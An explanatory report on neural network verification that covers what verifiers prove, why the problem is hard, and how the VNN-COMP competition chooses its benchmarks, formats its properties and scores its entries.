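# Neural network verification competitions: how entries are scored and what the results show about certified robustness

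## What the competitions ask a verifier to prove

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Since 2020, developers have entered their verifiers in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which compares them on a common set of problems. Neural network verification grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and circuits, and takes much of its vocabulary from that field.

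### What a network computes, and how it goes wrong

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, into another through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a fully specified mathematical function. A classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

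It can be hard to tell what a neural network computes even when every weight is known. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), gives two example networks, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The first uses only the weights 0, 1 and −1 and returns exactly the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), which suggests that it approximates the maximum. But at (−5, −5), where the maximum is −5, no ReLU receives a positive input, so all three output 0 and the network returns its final bias, 0.07.

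Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error, and the same change could also fool a different network trained on different data. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The best-known one, from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, is reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). It is a photograph of a panda with unnoticeable noise added, which the network labels "gibbon". Their method takes a single step, moving every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error.

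More testing does not solve the problem. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the paper points out that these cannot show that a network never gives a faulty instruction between the simulated cases. Testing also cannot cover every small change to an image. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the photograph has up to 3^3072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

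Attacks that follow the network's error, like the panda recipe, search this space far better than random sampling. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no misclassified input exists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the models on a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, labels 93.6% of the test images correctly, and 75.28% when an ensemble of four attacks may move each value by up to 8/255. The second figure is the share of images on which all four attacks failed, and a fifth attack might lower it.

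### Properties and the possible answers

A verifier needs an exact statement to prove. "The classifier is correct" is not exact enough, and as Bollig observes, anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Verifiers therefore check narrower statements, called *properties* or specifications, of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies these constraints". One ACAS Xu property, for instance, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" in a range of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

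The most common property in the research literature is *local robustness*. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen ε, if it gives the same answer on every input within ℓ∞ distance ε of x. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so the points (0.2, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.4), which differ by 0.05 and 0.1, are 0.1 apart. If a classifier is locally robust at an image, an adversary can change every pixel by up to ε without changing the label. Proving this for one image does not prove it for another, and a network can be locally robust around an image that it mislabels.

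A property is false if some allowed input, called a *counterexample*, breaks it. A verifier can report that the property is *proved*, or that it is *violated* and give a counterexample. It can also stop without an answer or run out of time. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it reaches a definite answer on every instance. Soundness alone is worth little, because a program that never gives a definite answer is also sound.

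A network's *certified accuracy* at a stated ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and a verifier proves robustness for 60 of those, finds counterexamples for 20 and times out on 10. The certified accuracy is 60%. An attack that found the same 20 counterexamples would give an accuracy under attack of 70%, so the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how incomplete verifiers also underestimate robustness, because their loose bounds cause them to miss some robust inputs. Certified accuracy also depends on which changes the adversary may make. *MRCert* (2026) computes it against patches placed on part of an image, and the result is not comparable with certified accuracy against small changes to every pixel.

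### An example by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

Two example properties are "y ≤ 2.5 for all allowed inputs" and "y ≤ 1.5 for all allowed inputs". A ReLU is active when its sum is positive, and outputs that sum. It is inactive when its sum is negative, and outputs 0. A sum of exactly 0 fits both cases. Two ReLUs make four combinations, and in each one y is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find.

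| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2·x1 | 2, for example at (1, 0) |
| 0 or more | 0 or less | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| 0 or less | 0 or more | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every allowed input, so the maximum of y is 2, which proves "y ≤ 2.5". The other property is false, and (1, 0) is a counterexample because both ReLUs output 1 there and y = 2. Verifiers avoid much of this casework by computing guaranteed bounds on y.

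Random testing would have caught the violation of "y ≤ 1.5" quickly, since about one allowed input in seven breaks it. If the threshold were 1.9999, the property would still be false, but only about one allowed input in 40,000 would break it. There is a more than 97% chance that a thousand random tests would all pass.

VNN-COMP hands a verifier the network in one file and the property in another, and the property file takes some getting used to, because it describes the counterexample. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the general scheme. The statement to prove is that every input meeting the input condition leads to an output meeting the output condition. The file turns this into a question of existence: is there an input that meets the input condition and whose output *fails* the output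 condition? In VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, the core of the file for "y ≤ 2.5" looks like this:

```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (> Y0 2.5))
```

Numbering starts at 0, so X0 and X1 are the inputs x1 and x2, and Y0 is y. The first two lines give the allowed inputs, and the last line is the opposite of the property. No input satisfies all three lines, so the right answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means the property is proved. For the other property, only the last number changes, to 1.5. An input can now satisfy all three lines, so the right answer is "sat", and the verifier must supply such an input, for example (1, 0), as evidence.

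A local robustness query has the same form. The input lines confine each pixel to within ε of its original value, and the output part joins one condition for each wrong class with "or": class 1 scores at least as high as the true class, or class 2 does, and so on. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the format never had a precise syntax, and developers ended up with mutually incompatible variants. The paper's replacement has a formal grammar and a defined meaning for every query.

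### Why the problem is hard

Two ReLUs gave four cases. With n ReLUs there are up to 2^n, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network, so nobody checks them all. Katz and colleagues found that once their program had fixed the case of about a tenth of the ReLUs, the others often had only one possible case. To prove one of the properties for an aircraft directly ahead, on 42 networks, the program split 52,080 times and took just under eight hours. The size of the input set also greatly affects the running time. Around one test point, the same program proved robustness in 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 but needed 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a distance of 0.1.

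There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are those whose solutions are quick to check but for which no one knows a method that is quick in every case, and a quick method for any one of them would yield a quick method for all. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem of this class. It asks whether one can choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list comes out true, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then the expression

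1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if at least one of the three q's is 1, and 0 if none is. Build one such piece for each of n clauses and add up the outputs. The sum reaches n exactly when all the clauses are true, so a verifier that always settled "the sum stays below n" quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the original proof, so the result stands. The construction had not handled fractional inputs properly, and no one had shown that a false property always has a counterexample short enough to write down and check in reasonable time. To close the second gap, Sälzer and Lange guess the case of every ReLU instead of guessing the input. What remains is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the cases. They also showed that the problem stays hard with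 a single layer of ReLUs and one output.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a construction much like the two-ReLU example above. It can start from any graph. Each node gets an input between 0 and 1, and each edge adds ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) to the output, which is the distance between the two inputs. The largest possible output is the largest number of edges that one can cut by dividing the nodes into two groups. That number is 2 for a triangle, but finding it for graphs in general is another famous hard problem.

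Soltanalian's main theorem shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that stays polynomial for every network, even after random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 has shifted every weight. Adding a little noise to the weights therefore does not, in general, make hard networks easy to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same kind of hardness for networks with a single input and layers only four neurons wide.

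These results all concern the worst case. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and the ACAS Xu proofs show that some are manageable. Theory doesn't settle how well verifiers work on the networks people build, so the verifiers have to be run to find out. Theory does predict that counterexamples will be easier to check than proofs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas a proof that none exists has no comparably short check that works in general.

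### The competition

VNN-COMP grew out of a workshop at a 2019 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, according to its website, and was first held in 2020. Brix and colleagues write that by then verifiers had become so numerous and specialised that practitioners struggled to choose one, and that developers tended to tune their methods to the test problems in their own papers. They list four aims for the competition: common file formats, fair comparison on hardware of equal cost, steering research towards useful problems, and bringing researchers together. The 2026 organisers come from universities and research institutes in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and several also belong to teams that enter verifiers. A separate contest, ARCH-COMP, covers networks that control a physical system in a closed loop.

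The first edition was a friendly competition without a winner, in which eight teams ran five benchmarks on their own machines. By 2022 there were eleven teams and twelve benchmarks, and an automated system ran everything on rented cloud computers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the latest edition also had eleven teams, with 13 tools, but many more problems. There were 3,618 *instances*, each with one network, one property and one time limit. Related instances form a *benchmark*, and participants' votes divided the 30 benchmarks into a regular track of 24 and an extended track of 6. The ACAS Xu networks of 2017 are still included, with 186 instances. Other benchmarks test whether an image classifier with 138 million parameters is robust, whether a network's predictions for a power grid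 stay within the limits of the transmission lines, or whether a learned database index keeps its errors bounded.

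## How benchmarks are proposed, chosen and run

The competition runs on a yearly cycle, from a call for participation in February to the presentation of results in July. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, asked for new benchmarks by 8 May and planned the vote on them for 29 May. Teams were to finish their verifiers by 30 June but submitted them in mid-July, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. Deadlines also slipped by about two weeks in 2025, according to that year's VNN-COMP website.

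### Proposing a benchmark

Anyone who can publish trained networks and the properties to check may propose a benchmark. In 2021 each team could propose one. In 2022 teams could also endorse outside proposals, which let companies contribute a problem without entering a verifier, according to Brix and colleagues. One of the 2026 benchmarks, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. The power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, comes from researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

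A proposal consists of the networks, the properties, a time limit for each instance, and a program that generates the instances from a random seed. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, so the same seed always produces the same instances. *Verification Benchmarks and Evaluation*, an online guide, explains that teams practise on instances from a known seed and the official run uses a new one. The organisers encouraged random generation in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2022, to stop teams from tuning their verifiers to particular instances.

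The seed changes some benchmarks more than others. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the proposers pick 100 random test images for each of two networks. In TLLVerifyBench, whose networks have a single output, the property compares that output with a random number, and whether it tests for above or below is also random. The seed changes almost nothing in ACAS Xu, because its properties have been fixed since 2017. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which gives the 186 instances.

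The rules cap the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes. Eleven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 used the full six hours, including safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each. But the cap is not always enforced. The limits for linearizenn, a benchmark about an aircraft taxiing controller, came to 15.0 hours, or 15 minutes for each of its 60 instances, and those for ml4acopf came to 11.5 hours, or 10 minutes for each of its 69. Ladner and colleagues list both totals alongside the six-hour rule without explaining the exceptions. The team behind the verifier CORA gives the 180 instances in its benchmark an average of only 30 seconds each, to encourage fast verification.

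### What the file formats allow

Proposers supply properties in VNN-LIB and networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file contains a network's weights and the operations it performs, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs. Developers also use ONNX files to run networks in products, so a verifier can check the same file that a product uses.

However, ONNX is too loosely defined to be a reliable basis for mathematical proofs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in one sentence with no mathematical definition. In 2024, a working group formed to define a subset of ONNX precisely for safety-related uses, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date.

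The first version of VNN-LIB could not express some of the properties that proposers cared about. A file could refer to only one network, with one input array and one output array, and could not refer to values inside the network. The format also had no trigonometric functions. Proposers got around these limits by building part of the property into the network.

- In linearizenn, the property compares the controller's output with a linear formula in the inputs, plus a margin. The proposers added connections that carry the inputs through to the output side, and then a layer that computes the formula.
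- In ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the property limits how far they may violate physical and operating constraints. Calculating the violations takes sines and cosines, so the proposers added those calculations to the network as extra layers.

Properties that involve two networks, or two runs of the same network, needed a similar workaround. Someone first had to merge the two copies into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents a verifier from reusing bounds computed for one copy on the other, and that the merged file is no longer the one in use.

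VNN-LIB 1.0 files are also long. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a local robustness property for a network with 792 inputs that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Files cannot refer to a data set either, so the CIFAR-100 benchmark needs a separate property file for each of its 200 images.

Matthew Daggitt, a developer of version 2.0, announced its release on the field's mailing list, vnn-list, in December 2025. In the new version, a file starts by declaring its networks, with a name, a number type and a shape for every input and output. It can declare several networks, several inputs or outputs per network, and values inside a network. It can also state that two declarations refer to the same network, or to networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A verifier can then transfer bounds from one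 to the other.

The two-ReLU network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), can serve as an example. Suppose the property is that y never falls when x1 rises and x2 stays the same. This compares two runs of one network, so version 1.0 could not express it directly. In version 2.0, leaving out the version number and the bounds on the inputs, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
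  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The first run has input X and output Y, and the second has input U and output V. As before, the file describes a counterexample, in which x1 is at least as large in the second run, x2 is the same, and the output is smaller. None exists, because x1 has a plus sign in both ReLUs, so the right answer is "unsat". Properties like this matter in practice for the NN4Sys benchmark networks that estimate how many database records match a query, because the estimate should not shrink when the query becomes broader.

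Roy and colleagues also had to give each query an exact meaning, although ONNX itself lacks one and keeps changing. They list what VNN-LIB needs from any network format, such as its number types and the function that each model computes, and define the language in terms of that list. A new release of ONNX then requires a new description of ONNX, but not a new version of VNN-LIB. They wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to ensure that its definitions are consistent. Version 2.0 files are not much shorter than before, because a condition on an image still has to refer to each pixel separately. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend writing properties in a higher-level language instead. They describe two, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which a user can define robustness once and apply it to a whole data set.

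The competition adopted version 2.0 quickly. All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both versions, and four new ones in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The names of these four match the new features: monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, a network with several kinds of input, and a nonlinear property for adaptive cruise control. Most verifiers could read most of the new files, and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

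### Leaving out the easy cases

A benchmark that every verifier solves completely can't rank them, so some proposers remove easy instances beforehand. The team that develops α,β-CROWN, the verifier that finished first in 2026, did this for three sets of image classifiers: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes) and ViT (two vision transformers).

The team first runs CROWN, a fast method for computing guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, and drops every image that CROWN alone can prove robust. For the ViT set, it also drops the images on which an attack succeeds. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes small steps towards a higher error and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. It takes 100 steps and restarts 1,000 times. The CIFAR-100 set keeps some images with known counterexamples, around 18% of the instances, because they can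 expose a verifier that reports false proofs.

As a result, the share of instances a verifier solves does not measure certified accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 600 of 1,000 test images correctly. Of these 600, CROWN proves robustness for 300, PGD finds counterexamples for 200, and 100 remain open. A stronger verifier confirms the 500 answers, proves robustness for 50 of the open cases and times out on the other 50. The certified accuracy is 35% (350 of the 1,000 images). If the benchmark contains only the 100 open cases, as in the ViT set, the verifier solves 50% of it. If the benchmark drops only the images that CROWN proves robust, the verifier solves 250 of 300 instances, or 83%.

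Other proposers control difficulty in different ways. The ml4acopf proposers adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violation until a simple PGD attack no longer found counterexamples. Challenging Certified Training mixes instances that α,β-CROWN solved quickly with some that it could not solve in 1,000 seconds. Relusplitter, the subject of *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, rewrites old networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify.

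### The vote and the 2026 set

Tool teams then vote on the benchmarks. In 2025 each team had one ballot. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. If all eleven teams that entered in 2026 voted, six votes were enough for the regular track. The organisers score the two tracks separately. They would have left out any benchmark without votes, but every proposal got at least one.

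*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A year later, the regular track had grown to 24 and the extended track had shrunk to 6. The benchmarks that moved from the extended track to the regular track included ml4acopf and VGGNet16, which has the largest network in the competition.

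The table lists about half of the regular track's benchmarks in order of network size, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. The input column counts only the inputs that can vary.

| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Budget (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeping a drone stable | 275 | 6 | 80 | 0.6 |
| cersyve | Certifying that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 0.3 |
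| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 6.0 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 6.0 |
| ViT | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 5.6 |
| linearizenn | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15.0 |
| ml4acopf | Predicting power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 11.5 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 5.6 |
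| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 5.6 |
| NN4Sys | Database and video-streaming tasks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 6.0 |
| TLLVerifyBench | None (randomly generated) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 5.3 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 6.0 |

A large network is not necessarily hard to verify. The biggest TLLVerifyBench network has 67 million parameters, but many of its weights are zero and it has only two inputs. Some VGGNet16 properties let an adversary change a single pixel, while others let it change all 150,528 colour values.

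Proposers have also simplified some networks so that verifiers can handle them. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of their test images correctly. For the learned database index in NN4Sys, the original design uses one network to choose among several others. Verifiers could not easily handle this switching, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace them all. For the YOLO benchmark on detecting objects in images, its proposers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

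### Tuning and running the verifiers

Teams have several weeks to prepare for the benchmarks. They may choose different settings for each benchmark, as long as they fix them before the final instances become public. The random seed keeps the particular images or thresholds secret, but teams usually know the networks in advance. Brix and colleagues add that in practice teams could also tune for individual networks, since a verifier can choose its settings from a network's statistics.

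Teams use this freedom to different degrees. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version of its verifier and tells users to choose the main version for any other purpose. NNV's developers adapt their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their verifier needs no tuning. Under VNN-COMP's guidance for papers about the 2026 entries, developers should state whether they configured their verifier for the competition and, if so, how for each category.

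Tuning makes the results less useful to someone with a new problem, because they show what a verifier can do when its own developers have configured it for the task. The best verifiers combine many methods with many settings, and Brix and colleagues note that performance can depend heavily on which methods and settings are chosen. They suggested restricting tuning, and in 2026 the organisers still listed this among their ideas for future editions.

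Each team submits scripts that install its verifier, prepare it for an instance and run it. In 2021 the organisers started the installation by hand and often had to sort out errors with the teams. Since 2022 an automated system has done this work. A team enters the address of its code on a website, and the system rents an Amazon cloud machine, installs the verifier, runs it on the chosen benchmarks and shuts the machine down. Teams can make as many trial runs as they like.

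Teams choose between three types of machine that cost about the same to rent:

- 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory, without a graphics processor (GPU)
- 32 cores and 128 GB, with a newer GPU
- 8 cores and 61 GB, with an older GPU

Amazon's "cores" here are virtual. Equal cost is a compromise, because a machine ideal for verifiers that rely on GPUs would put the others at a disadvantage, and vice versa. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the middle option and three on the machine without a GPU.

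Verifiers also differ in how long they take to start. The organisers measure this on trivial networks and adjust the time limits accordingly. In 2026 the delay ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the adjustment, ACT would lose more than half of its 20 seconds on each safeNLP instance.

The time limits of all 30 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so a verifier that always ran out of time would run for just over six days. At the 2022 price of about three dollars an hour, that would cost roughly $440, excluding trial runs. Ladner and colleagues describe the total expense as high. They have published the evaluation software so that teams can test on their own servers, and hope this will eventually make it easier to stop using Amazon's machines.

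### Who sets the problems

Members of competing teams proposed or co-proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, YOLO, LSNC-ReLU, NN4Sys (with researchers at Northeastern University) and SoundnessBench, which tests verifiers for false proofs. Stanley Bak, one of the competition's two general chairs and a developer of the second-placed verifier, vibecheck, proposed or co-proposed three more.

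Proposing benchmarks gives a team several possible advantages. It has had the longest time to study its own networks, and it can pick the kinds of network and property that its method handles well. For example, the α,β-CROWN team used CROWN's bounds in training the CIFAR-100 networks, and training with such bounds tends to make a network easier to verify with the same method. The team can then vote for its own proposals.

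The rules limit these advantages. No team can put a benchmark into the regular track on its own, although a single vote, possibly the proposer's, is enough for the extended track. The organisers published the voting results in 2025, and anyone can download the networks and properties. The fresh seed prevents a team from preparing answers to particular instances. The filtering partly works against the α,β-CROWN team, because it removes images that the team's own basic method is certain to prove robust. Long familiarity with a network is still an advantage, though, and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks date from 2022.

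Brix and colleagues defend open proposals, arguing that with problems from both participants and industry, the competition can show which verifiers suit specialised tasks as well as which do best on the usual ones. Competitors also supply problems for the SAT Competition, a contest in a neighbouring field between programs that solve logical formulas. According to its *Benchmarks* page, every team in the main track must submit 20 instances. All must be new to the competition, and at least ten must be neither too easy for a standard solver nor too hard for the team's own. VNN-COMP, by contrast, reuses many benchmarks from year to year.

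The 2026 scores give some idea of how much the conflict of interest could have mattered. The best verifier on each benchmark receives 100 points, so the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks were worth at most 700 of the 2,400 points in the regular track. Its verifier scored 2,344, so it averaged at least 96.7 points on the other 17 benchmarks and was clearly strong on problems that its developers had not proposed. Its first place is less secure, because it led vibecheck by 65.4 points, less than the value of a single benchmark.

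## How an entry is scored

On each instance, a verifier earns 10 points for a right answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. It gets no points for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". The organisers convert its points on each benchmark into a score out of 100, then add up these scores.

points = 10 × right answers − 150 × wrong answers
benchmark score = 100 × points / points of the best verifier on that benchmark
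total = sum of the benchmark scores

If a verifier's points on a benchmark total less than 0, it scores 0 on that benchmark. This is not in the written rules, but it holds throughout the result tables. The table below uses figures from Kaulen and colleagues for two 2025 benchmarks, cersyve (12 instances) and safeNLP (1,080 instances).

| Verifier | cersyve: right / wrong | Score | safeNLP: right / wrong | Score |
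|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 12 / 0 | 100 | 1,080 / 0 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 / 0 | 83.3 | 1,070 / 0 | 99.1 |
| PyRAT | 8 / 0 | 66.7 | 978 / 0 | 90.6 |
| nnenum | did not enter | – | 976 / 0 | 90.4 |
| CORA | 11 / 1 | 0 | 982 / 1 | 89.5 |
| SobolBox | 6 / 0 | 50.0 | 1,010 / 21 | 64.4 |
| NNV | 3 / 0 | 25.0 | 348 / 0 | 32.2 |

SobolBox, for example, earned 10 × 1,010 − 150 × 21 = 6,950 points on safeNLP. The best verifier earned 10,800, so SobolBox scored 100 × 6,950 / 10,800 = 64.4. The organisers published two sets of scores in 2025, one with a strict check of counterexamples and one with a looser check. They ranked entries by the strict scores, which this report also uses unless stated otherwise.

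### When a guess pays

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. If a verifier guesses on an instance it has not settled, with probability p of being right, it gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%.

A verifier gains nothing by guessing "violated" without a counterexample, but it can gain points by guessing "proved". The organisers usually don't know the true answer, so they count "proved" as wrong only if another verifier submits a valid counterexample. An incorrect "proved" that nobody refutes earns the same 10 points as a correct one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance that a competitor finds a counterexample is below 6.25%.

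On some benchmarks, a program could do well without verifying anything. Of the 60 properties in linearizenn in 2025, 59 were true, so a program that always answered "proved" would have earned 590 − 150 = 440 of 600 points, for a score of 73.3. NNV, which settled 41 instances without an error, scored 68.3. On NN4Sys, all 194 properties were true, so the same program would have scored 100, against 20.6 for PyRAT. Brix and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in their review of the first three editions and suggested that every benchmark contain a certain share of false properties. The strategy fails badly on ACAS Xu, where 47 of the 186 properties are false and the program would have received −5,660 points.

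The 93.75% threshold applies only if a verifier has at least 150 points to lose. Because a negative total counts as 0, a verifier with a smaller total, c, can lose only c points. Guessing then raises its expected score if the chance of being right is above c/(c + 10), which is 75% for a verifier with 30 points. Once the total is below zero, further errors don't change the score. On SAT ReLU, a benchmark built from logic puzzles with known answers, SobolBox had 10 right answers and 33 wrong ones, for −4,850 points. One error would have been enough to bring its score to 0, so the other 32 made no difference. A verifier can't see its total while it runs, so it can't exploit this from one instance to the next. But a team that expects to do badly on a benchmark has little to lose by trying a risky method there.

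### What one error costs

Since every benchmark is worth at most 100 points, an instance counts for more in a small benchmark. When the best verifier solves every instance, one cersyve instance is worth 8.3 points of the final total and one safeNLP instance is worth 0.09. NeuralSAT lost 16.7 points by leaving two cersyve instances unsolved, but only 0.9 points by leaving ten safeNLP instances unsolved.

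The difference is most striking for errors. CORA made one error on safeNLP, which lowered its score from 90.9 to 89.5, and one on cersyve, which lowered its score from 91.7 to 0 and put it behind NNV, a verifier with three right answers. On any benchmark with 16 instances or fewer, a single error brings the score down to 0, because one wrong answer cancels 15 right ones. VGGNet16 has 18 instances, so 17 right answers and one wrong one leave 20 of 180 points, a score of 11.1. An error on a benchmark this small can lower a score by more than α,β-CROWN's whole lead in 2026.

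Weighting benchmarks equally stops those with many instances from dominating the ranking. safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, had 40% of all instances in the 2025 regular track and would have dominated if the organisers had added up points. But equal weighting also makes a false proof count for less on a large benchmark, where it is just as dangerous. CORA's penalty for its error on cersyve was about 66 times as large as for its error on a larger benchmark.

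The rule also penalizes errors less when they cluster on a few benchmarks. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report 405 right answers and 41 wrong ones for CGDTest, a testing program that searches for counterexamples by gradient descent. It often reported properties as proved when other verifiers found counterexamples to them. The penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points at the time, so over all benchmarks CGDTest would have had 4,050 − 4,100 = −50 points before bonuses for speed. With each benchmark scored separately, it got 408.4 points and came fifth of eleven.

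### How a score depends on the other entries

A verifier's score on a benchmark can change even if its own answers stay the same, because the formula divides its points by the best verifier's points. This happened on CIFAR-100 in 2025. Under the strict check of counterexamples, NNV had 190 proofs and no errors, which gave it 1,900 points and the top score. α,β-CROWN had 1,290 points and scored 67.9. Under the looser check, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, which took it to −1,140 points and a score of 0. With the same points as before, α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100 and PyRAT's rose from 45.3 to 66.7.

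A new entry can reverse the order of two others. In this invented example, benchmark X has 20 instances, benchmark Y has 10, and no entry makes an error.

| Verifier | Solved on X | Solved on Y | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 100 + 70 = 170 | 50 + 70 = 120 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 60 + 100 = 160 | 30 + 100 = 130 |
| C | 20 | 0 | – | 100 + 0 = 100 |

Entry A wins if entry C does not compete. If C competes and doubles the best result on benchmark X, the scores of A and B on X are halved. A loses 50 points and B loses only 30, so B wins, even though C comes last.

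One verifier's presence can in principle change the order of the others, but it did not affect the 2025 ranking. Removing any one of the seven verifiers from the regular track, with the others' points unchanged, leaves the remaining six in the same order. The gaps between them were too large for the order to change, and two or more verifiers shared the top score on many benchmarks.

A verifier can also score 100 without proving every property. On the ViT benchmark, which was in the extended track in 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 100 for proving 125 of 200 properties, while no other verifier proved more than 83.

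### Entering only some benchmarks

A verifier scores zero on a benchmark it skips and can't score below zero on one it enters, so entering a benchmark never lowers its total. A specialised verifier misses the chance to score points on the benchmarks it skips. FastBATLLNN, for instance, works only on the type of network in TLLVerifyBench, a benchmark proposed by FastBATLLNN's developer. In 2022 it scored the maximum of 100 on that benchmark but came ninth of eleven overall.

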